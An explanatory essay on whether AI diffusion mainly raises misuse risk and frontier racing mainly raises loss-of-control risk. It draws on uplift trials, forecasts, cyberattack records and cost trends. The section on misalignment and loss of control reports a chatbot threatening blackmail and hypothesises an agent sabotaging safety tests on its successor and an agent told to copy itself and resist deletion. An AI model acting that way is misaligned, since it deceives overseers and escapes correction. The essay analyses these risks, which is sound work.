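# Misuse and loss of control as the dangers of AI diffusion and AI racing

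## The two strategies, the two risks and the claim that links them

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for how its country will build, buy, use and regulate artificial intelligence. Such plans have two competing aims. One is diffusion, the spread of AI systems to many users, firms and countries through paid services or downloadable models. The other is a lead at the frontier, which means having the most capable AI systems at the time. Both need chips, electricity, skilled people and money, so a government usually has to decide which comes first. An adoption-first strategy prioritizes wide use of AI, and a frontier-first strategy prioritizes a lead at the frontier. Frontier racing is narrower than a frontier-first strategy. It means giving up some caution to speed up work on the most capable AI and get there before a rival.

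Writers on AI strategy often associate diffusion and racing with different risks. They argue that spreading AI widely mainly raises the risk that somebody misuses it, while racing mainly raises the risk that its makers lose control of it. A government that accepted this view would treat its choice of strategy as a choice between these risks, and would pick safety measures that address the risk it had chosen.

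### The case for diffusion and the case for the frontier

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the adoption-first case in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for RAND, an American policy research institute. He thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race. He expects a marathon, and most of the paper sets out a national strategy for running one. National security circles instead expect a sprint with China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at all mental work, and think the next few years will settle it.

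His reasoning is historical. Electricity did little for American productivity when the dynamo appeared. In the retelling by Masoud (2026), *Diffuse and Democratize*, the gains came decades later, after factories had reorganised and workers had retrained. Attempts to hoard such technologies have a poor record too. Britain tried to keep its steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution, but many left anyway. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Ding reports slow timetables across more than ten general-purpose technologies. He concedes that AI could break the pattern if AI systems speed up their own development and adoption, but he doubts it. He points to an OpenAI project in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy output. The adoption-first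 case depends heavily on adoption being slow, and one small team's experience is weak evidence about a whole economy.

For the frontier-first case, the most careful statement comes from two of its critics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view before arguing that racing is in nobody's interest. By their definition, a country races to AGI if its actions on frontier AI serve mainly to speed up its own development and so reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. They find four assumptions underneath:

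- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing already, or probably will.

Proponents add that AGI would bring large benefits in medicine and growth, and that it is better to have them early. They also expect safety research to need capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so going slowly would hold back safety too. And if AI starts to improve AI, a small lead could widen very fast.

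Two countries deciding whether to race face a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with payoffs in which only the ordering matters. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had.

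Real advocates mix the two strategies more than the reconstruction suggests. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier capabilities and ranks model intelligence as the most important front of the competition. It also calls for faster adoption at home and exports of American AI, because a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them better. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial stake in this debate. The camps differ mostly in how they would spend additional money. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes the choices for the United States. A sprinter would build huge data centres for training models, hoard advanced chips, and perhaps scrap a fighter or submarine programme to pay for it. A marathoner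 would put smaller data centres near users, hold down costs and spend on running finished models.

### Why neither country is a pure case

Adoption figures do not support comparing the two strategies by treating the United States as the example of racing and China as the example of diffusion. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares three surveys whose results conflict.

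| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Part of the conflict comes from counting different things. An organisational survey counts a firm that runs one chatbot pilot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI, and in the SAS survey the United States was in fact slightly ahead on full implementation. Microsoft's percentages are higher for the United States, but they imply about 150 million Chinese users against 58 million Americans. Microsoft's newer *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts American use at 31.3% of working-age people in the first quarter of the year, only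 21st in the world. The Chinese figure is less reliable than the American one because Microsoft's data cover parts of China poorly, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes.

Other measures are just as mixed. China had more than five times as many factory robots in operation as the United States in 2024, but the United States leads in cloud computing, through which many firms get their AI. Some American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. CSIS calls both countries' strategies incomplete. An assessor therefore cannot test the two strategies by comparing the two countries' safety records.

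### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. The standard example is a group that designs a pathogen with a model's help when it would have failed with textbooks and a search engine. A model's uplift is how much more a person can do with it than with the other tools available. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses a wider definition of misuse, so its misuse ratings also cover careless and accidental harm.

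The harm from uplift also depends on the offense-defense balance, or whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, which varies by field. Anthropic reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month using the company's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. Ding is not convinced that AI will help hackers more than the people defending against them. In biology, Barnett and Scher think weapons are much easier to make than defenses.

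Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, cites an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended such messages. The report also describes how a mismatch can arise during training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place.

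Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot be stopped or corrected in time. The chatbot and the coin agent were still under control, because their developers could switch them off or retrain them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how control could be lost during *handoff*, when AI companies turn their own research over to AI agents. In the example, a misaligned agent sabotages the safety tests on the next model. The company, unaware of the problem, then uses that model for its research with too few safeguards, and the misalignment carries on into later systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would require three things: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Misalignment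 affects the second of these, so it is one cause of loss of control but does not guarantee it.

These definitions are not standard, and the alternatives differ enough to change an assessor's answer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition that policymakers could use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI far below human level can already take some control away from people. The definition of loss of control in *The Shadow Self* (2026) covers any action by an AI agent outside ethical norms, which makes misuse a subtype of loss of control and leaves no way to ask whether a strategy trades one for the other.

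The distinction between active and passive loss of control matters particularly for diffusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the active kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It separates this from the passive kind, in which a society relies so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control erodes without any system resisting it. Passive loss of control is defined in nearly the same terms as wide adoption, so an assessor who counts it will almost automatically find that diffusion causes loss of control, and should report it separately.

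Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a person downloads an AI agent, removes its restrictions, tells it to copy itself wherever it can and to resist deletion, and then cannot call it back. The person might be acting out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or attachment to the system. At the moment of release the agent is doing what its operator wants, so it is not misaligned, and if the operator meant serious harm, the act is misuse. The result is still a system that nobody controls. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorts loss-of-control scenarios partly by whether somebody designed or instructed the system to undermine control, which leaves room for this case. It makes sense to count the case once, under misuse if the intent was harmful, and to note that it ended in loss of control. Counting it under loss of control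 instead would make diffusion appear to carry more of that risk, even though the facts were the same.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that better alignment can make misuse easier, because a would-be tyrant needs an AI that reliably does as told. This creates a real tension between the two risks, but it is a trade-off between ways of building AI. It lends the claim about national strategies some plausibility but does not establish it, since a country can build obedient or disobedient systems under either strategy.

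### The claim as three propositions

The common claim packs together three statements that could be true or false separately:

1. The diffusion proposition: diffusion raises misuse risk more than it raises loss-of-control risk.
2. The racing proposition: racing raises loss-of-control risk more than it raises misuse risk.
3. The trade proposition: a country that shifts from one strategy to the other lowers one risk and raises the other.

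The trade proposition does not follow from the other two. Simple algebra shows why, using letters for the expected harm that each strategy adds.

| | Added misuse | Added loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | a | b |
| Racing | c | d |

The diffusion proposition is that a is greater than b, and the racing proposition is that d is greater than c. Moving between the strategies trades one risk for the other only if a is greater than c and d is greater than b, or if both inequalities are reversed. With invented values of a = 5, b = 4, c = 1 and d = 3, diffusion adds mainly misuse and racing adds mainly loss of control, as claimed. But a country that moves from racing to diffusion raises both risks, misuse by 4 and loss of control by 1.

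The trade proposition is in one way the easiest to test, because it compares misuse with misuse and loss of control with loss of control. Testing the other two requires a common scale for a terrorist attack and an uncontrollable AI system. The table simplifies by treating the strategies as alternatives whose effects add up, but a country can pursue both, and the models that spread this year are often the ones that a race produced last year.

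Expert ratings give some reason to doubt the claimed trade between misuse and loss of control. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt to frontier development, rate several futures by risk. An American national project that races for dominance scores high on loss of control and low on misuse, as the racing proposition predicts. A light-touch future, in which private companies compete and capable models spread freely, scores high on both. By these ratings, a government that gave up the national project for the light-touch future would raise the risk of misuse without lowering the risk of loss of control. It would lower two risks that the claim doesn't cover, from high to middling: war between great powers, and a harmful order, such as a global authoritarian regime, becoming permanent. The ratings are the judgement of two authors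 with a declared preference, and the light-touch future is a poor stand-in for a deliberate adoption-first strategy because it contains plenty of corporate racing. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, also expect hasty competition to raise both misuse and loss of control.

### Distinctions the claim runs together

"Diffusion" covers two very different ways of making AI available. A company that offers its model as a monitored service can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people can download, and once they have, its developer can do none of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of released weights as international and irreversible, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. Helping hospitals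 use a service already on the market gives very little help to someone who wants to make a poison, while publishing the weights of a model that is good at chemistry might help them a great deal. An estimate of "the misuse risk of diffusion" that averages the two would therefore be inaccurate for both.

Building frontier AI also differs from racing to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by what drives a country's decisions, so a country could in principle build the world's most capable systems without racing, if it still stopped whenever a safety test went badly. Anthropic argues that such caution is easier with a large lead than in a close contest, while Ding doubts that a large lead is necessarily safer. Either way, spending on frontier models is a bad measure of racing. Shortened safety tests and releases despite poor test results would be better signs.

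The third confusion is between where a danger first appears and what makes it more likely. Mythos Preview is a frontier model that can find and chain together software flaws on its own, and Anthropic released it only to selected partners in April 2026. The danger of criminals using such an ability grows as similar models reach more people. Defenders can repair their systems during the adaptation buffer, which is the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. Faster frontier work makes this period start sooner, and faster diffusion makes it end sooner. Loss of control can also begin inside a company before any release, as in the *Handoff* scenario, and still become more likely or more harmful when customers give AI agents broad permissions over power grids and payment systems.

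### The order of work for an assessor

The main effects to estimate first are how much a particular form of diffusion adds to misuse, and how much racing, as distinct from building, adds to loss of control. Each estimate needs a stated baseline, because a country that withholds a model changes little if an equally good one is already free to download abroad.

The trade proposition depends on whether wide adoption also increases the risk of loss of control, and whether racing also increases the risk of misuse. If either cross-effect is large, changing strategy may not provide the safety it seems to offer.

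It makes sense to compare the two risks only after that, by likelihood, severity and whether the damage can be undone. Measures come last, since a measure against one risk can worsen the other. Measures also differ in their targets. A fixed-capability target is one dangerous level of ability, such as competent help with a bioweapon, in any system that has it. A frontier target is whichever systems are the most capable at the time. A rule for frontier systems stops covering a model once better ones arrive, even if that model can still help with a bioweapon and so remains a fixed-capability target.

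## Estimating how much wider access raises misuse risk

An estimate of misuse risk needs four quantities: the number of people who can use a capable AI system, the share of them who intend mass harm, the uplift they get from the system, and the practical obstacles that remain. Multiplying the number of users by the share with harmful intent gives N, the number of actors. Uplift and obstacles together determine p, the chance that one actor succeeds in a given year. The share with harmful intent is the hardest to estimate because people planning mass murder won't disclose it in surveys. Any worked example therefore has to use an invented figure for that share.

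### The many-actors formula

Suppose each of N actors succeeds with probability p, and one actor's result has no bearing on another's. One actor fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With an invented p of 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the formula gives these results.

| Actors | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
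|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

This arithmetic is the core of the case for linking diffusion with misuse. A chance that looks negligible for any one person can become near certainty across a million people. While the average number of successes is well below one, doubling either N or p roughly doubles the risk of at least one success. Above one, that risk approaches certainty, but the number of successful attacks keeps growing, so the average is the better measure.

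N should count only would-be attackers, since most people use AI for ordinary tasks such as homework or spreadsheets. If a billion people have access and one in a million of them would attempt mass harm, N is 1,000. With p at 0.00001, these people pose a yearly risk of 1.0% without help from AI. That risk rises to 1.4% if AI multiplies p by 1.4, and to 4.9% if AI multiplies it by five. Only the increase, 0.4 or 3.9 percentage points, should be attributed to AI.

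An attacker has to pass several stages, such as getting materials, doing the technical work and carrying out the attack, and p is the product of the chances of passing each one. Suppose only one attacker in a hundred can get the materials, with or without AI. That makes p, and therefore the risk AI adds, a hundred times smaller than if every attacker could get them. But if AI makes attackers five times as likely to succeed at the technical work, p is still five times as large as it would be without AI, unless an obstacle stops every attacker.

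### Where the formula goes wrong

The outcomes of AI-assisted attacks are correlated because many attackers rely on the same few models. An effective safeguard, or a way around it, therefore affects most of them at once. If a model gives bad advice about a step, everyone who follows that advice fails at the same point.

Suppose the average p is still 0.00001 but depends on one shared unknown. There is a 10% chance that current models are good enough to help, which would make p 0.0001 for every actor, and a 90% chance that they are useless and p is zero. With 1,000 actors, the chance of at least one success hardly changes, falling from 1.0% to 0.95%. With a million, it falls from near certainty to about 10%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one successful attack, and the error is largest when the formula gives the highest probabilities. It also understates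 how many attacks would succeed if the models do help. With a million actors, the average is still ten successes, but that now reflects a 10% chance of about a hundred and a 90% chance of none. Imitation makes this clustering worse, because one successful attacker can inspire or teach the next.

Actors also differ in their p. A trained microbiologist with a laboratory has a far better chance than an angry teenager. If an assessor knew the true average of p, treating everyone as average would only slightly understate the risk. But studies usually measure a typical person, whose p can be far below the average. If 999 novices each have a p of 0.000001 and one expert has a p of 0.01, the true risk is about 1.1%. An assessor who measured a novice and applied the result to all 1,000 people would estimate 0.1%.

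The same mistake can also lead an assessor to overestimate the risk from diffusion. Suppose wider access brings in another 1,000 people, all novices, and the risk rises from about 1.1% to 1.2%. An assessor who gave the newcomers the average p of the original group would conclude that the risk had doubled. Skilled and determined people tend to get useful tools early, so the last people a diffusion policy reaches probably add less risk per person than those who already had access.

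AI may also be widening the differences. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that AI agents can now run some biological design work on their own, which opens specialised tools to more people. It says the agents also let experts test and refine many more designs. A study of novices would not measure this effect on experts.

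### Why a dangerous ability keeps spreading

N depends on who can get a system with a particular ability, and that group grows even if governments do nothing. The AI policy researcher Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this growth. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but matching any level of performance already reached quickly gets cheaper. A policy aimed at the frontier, such as tracking progress towards AGI, can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters, while one aimed at a fixed capability, such as stopping novices from getting competent help with smallpox, has to cover more systems and more people every year.

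Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology did not develop that way. In AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Most misuse worries concern fixed capabilities. For example, a terrorist who wants one particular pathogen gains nothing from better models existing elsewhere.

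*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives a formal account of the mechanism. It focuses on how much performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute, the computing power used to create a model. Performance per dollar improves as chips get cheaper and as algorithms need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

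Each improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. If efficiency improves tenfold, a model that cost $100 million to train costs $10 million, and a company that still spends $100 million gets what would have cost $1 billion before. Large investors therefore reach a new ability first and can stay ahead while others catch up to their earlier level.

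That lead protects the public only if the leader can use it for defense. Better models can find and fix the software flaws that attackers would exploit with weaker ones. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field, and suggest that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also note that some dangerous abilities might need little compute. AlphaFold, a protein predictor, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

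For simplicity, their model assumes that actors use only AI systems they train themselves. Few terrorists would do that. They would rent or download a system, so they can gain an ability long before they could afford to build it. Falling training costs matter to misuse mainly because they increase the number of suppliers, any one of which could make the ability widely available by publishing weights without effective safeguards.

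### How fast, and how far behind

The newest estimate of falling costs is for running a model, not training one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

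The price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other methods give very different figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year for the fall in the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, at a given level of performance. It also cites a study that found the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another.

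None of these figures measures the cost of a dangerous ability. No benchmark in the Epoch AI estimate tests whether a model can guide someone through a laboratory procedure. A price of 30 cents a question would also do little to deter someone planning a biological attack. Lower prices should matter more in hacking, where an attacker may want to run agents against thousands of targets, and for anyone who wants to run a model on a private machine where no company can monitor it.

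Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The comparison used two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a composite index, and a ranking based on users' preferences. A group with a few servers could run larger open-weight models and would face a shorter delay. These measures cover general performance, so the lag in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, could be longer or shorter.

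### Evidence from biology

The formula would matter most in biology, because one success could kill a very large number of people. Biology also has the best direct measurement of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training covered safety rules and how to use AI. All participants could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

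The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the ratio of these two rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate with AI divided by the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. In the invented case of 1,000 actors, the middle estimate would raise the yearly risk from 1.0% to 1.4%, and the ends of the range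 would put it at 0.7% or 2.6%. This conversion makes the strong assumption that uplift on a whole attack would equal uplift on one laboratory task.

Computer-based tests show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. That made them about 3.4 times as accurate; the paper's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Models had looked even stronger when tested on their own. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

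A lack of hands-on skill only partly explains the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They concentrated on a core task that required participants to make a plan on paper before doing anything by hand. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them had chosen correctly according to the original coding. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), although nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have done equally well with good ones.

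The bad plans often came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI gave novices at most limited help in mid-2025, but a weak guide to December 2026, when models are far stronger. Repeating the trial with current models would probably improve the estimate more than any other single study.

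### What forecasters expect

Estimating the risk of mass death from laboratory uplift requires judgement, which several groups have collected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combined historical cases with expert judgement in a simple model of attacks by lone individuals.

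The third set of forecasts concerns the laboratory trial itself. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people: biosecurity experts, virologists, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median guess of 40%.

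| Source | Event | Yearly risk at baseline | Assumed change | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% | 10 percentage points more science graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps them plan an attack | 1.0% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | LLMs gain several abilities in biology | 1.5% |
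| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | A repeat of the trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The assumed changes add between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. GovAI equates its own increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. These forecasts are conditional. GovAI's model assumes that AI raises the success rate by ten percentage points, but in the trial the AI group's success rate was slightly lower than the other group's.

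These figures are only rough estimates of misuse risk. The survey by Parry and colleagues counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", so part of the 0.3% is unrelated to misuse. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of the survey's forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Experts who overestimated AI's help in a laboratory may also have overestimated its contribution to an epidemic. When respondents learned the trial's results, their median forecast fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, which suggests that most of them thought the danger depended on much besides AI's help to novices in the laboratory.

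Forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected a fivefold uplift for novices in the laboratory to only about double the risk of an outbreak. Much of the baseline risk presumably comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills, and neither depends on whether novices get help. Multiplying the whole baseline by five would give an estimate more than twice as high as the forecast.

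### Evidence from cyberattacks

Hacking has a long record of real cases, while the evidence on biological attacks is mostly trials and opinions. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists cyberattacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It contains 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. If reports continued at the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 figure.

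AI's role in attacks has also changed. The database lists no cases from 2024 in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself, but it lists 13 from 2025 and 79 from 2026. In most of the 289 attacks since 2023, AI only assisted a person, while 25 attacks ran on their own.

In some of the 2025 entries, AI appears to have increased what people with modest skills could do. In one, someone built a ransomware service without conventional coding, and in another, a novice assembled malware. The database grades AI use in both as confirmed, meaning that an investigator, a victim, a government or the model's provider stated it with evidence. Two others link teenagers with AI-written programs to incidents at the Japanese companies Kaikatsu Frontier and Rakuten Mobile, but the database grades AI use in those only as "suspected". The database also includes deepfake fraud, such as fake video calls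 from company executives. Such fraud requires no hacking skill and provides little evidence about whether AI helps anyone break into a power grid.

These are counts of published reports, and security firms now look much harder for AI use in attacks than they did in 2024. A rise in reports could reflect more attacks, more attention or more openness from AI companies about what their customers do. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

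Survey data, which do not depend on anyone writing up an attack, are less alarming. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos from June and September 2026, after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is evidence against a sudden surge in ordinary cybercrime, but three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would miss an attack on a company or a ministry.

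Defenders have been using the same abilities. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that major organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The spike followed the limited release of Mythos Preview. Once a flaw is disclosed, the software's owner can fix it, but attackers also learn where to look on machines whose owners are slow to install the fix.

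The many-actors formula is of little use for ordinary cybercrime, because at least one attack is certain to succeed every year, with or without AI. It is more useful to estimate the number of successful attacks and the damage each one does. The formula is useful for rare, very large events, such as an attack that cripples a national power grid.

No major terrorist attack in which AI played a central part appears to have happened yet. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They present two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first attack may occur, worded so that events can prove them wrong. This is valuable because almost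 any incident in this field can seem to confirm somebody's warning. However, the predictions are about how the attack may happen, so even if all nine were correct, they would not establish how likely it is in a given year.

### Adoption also adds targets

Diffusion gives attackers targets as well as tools, but the estimate so far has covered only the tools. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). According to Futurism (November 2026), the company's own investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

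The tool belonged to Binance. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new part of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. In the estimate, the attackers' p rose because Binance had adopted AI, regardless of what AI the attackers had access to. Restricting who may use powerful models would not have removed that weakness.

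Not all of the $6.3 billion can be attributed to AI adoption, because North Korean hackers robbed cryptocurrency exchanges long before exchanges had AI tools, and a team willing to prepare for months might have found another way in. But the case shows that any estimate that counts only attackers with AI is incomplete. A country that puts AI agents inside its banks, hospitals and ministries creates new points of entry, and their number grows with adoption even if every model in use is a closely monitored service.

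### Materials, equipment and tacit skill

Sceptics of the many-actors argument reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment, money, time and tacit skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. Tacit skill is know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. History gives the sceptics some support. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the AI threats people fear remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to gain from AI gradually, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

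The laboratory trial provides evidence both for and against this objection. Every participant had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, yet only about 6% finished the core tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, so p for a complete attack by a novice must be well below the trial's success rates. But more than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to culture cells within eight weeks.

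Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue with four colleagues at SecureBio that "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They contend that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The disagreement is therefore about how often a novice would meet a problem that normally requires an expert, and whether a model could solve it instead. In the 2025 trial the models often could not, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models had improved, so that result is less certain to hold now.

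Machines might eventually take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and the demonstrations used only DNA, not cells or animals. They do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, reported in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that professional scientists still get less from AI in lab work than in their other work.

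The objection succeeds against the claim that a million people with chatbots are a million potential mass killers. It lowers both p and N, because people who cannot get materials often give up before they try. It is weaker against the claim that AI raises the risk above its earlier level, since obstacles that predate AI lower the risk both with and without it. The preference for cheap and reliable tools offers little long-term reassurance, because AI systems have been getting cheaper and more reliable.

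### How much of the risk belongs to diffusion

The forecasts concern what models can do, while a national strategy affects the narrower question of who gets a model with those abilities, in what form and how soon. Two more quantities give a rough estimate of the strategy's share of the risk. Let r be the yearly risk that an open release adds, and let L be the number of years until somebody else would have released an equally capable model. The release then adds a total risk of about r × L, because after L years the danger would have existed anyway.

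If r is between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, the range of the three forecasts, a release adds that amount once when L is one year, and 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points once when L is three months. Taking r from the forecasts probably makes these figures too high, since the forecasters did not assume that all of the added risk would come from open-weight models. The figures also hold only if current models can give the kind of help the forecasts describe, which no published laboratory trial has shown.

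L, the time until someone else releases an equivalent model, is the weak point of the calculation. It is short for a developer that copies what others have already published, but could be long for the leading developer of open-weight models, which may have no close rivals. If every government and company assumes that a rival will soon release an equivalent model, each can call its own contribution negligible even though together they bring the danger forward by years.

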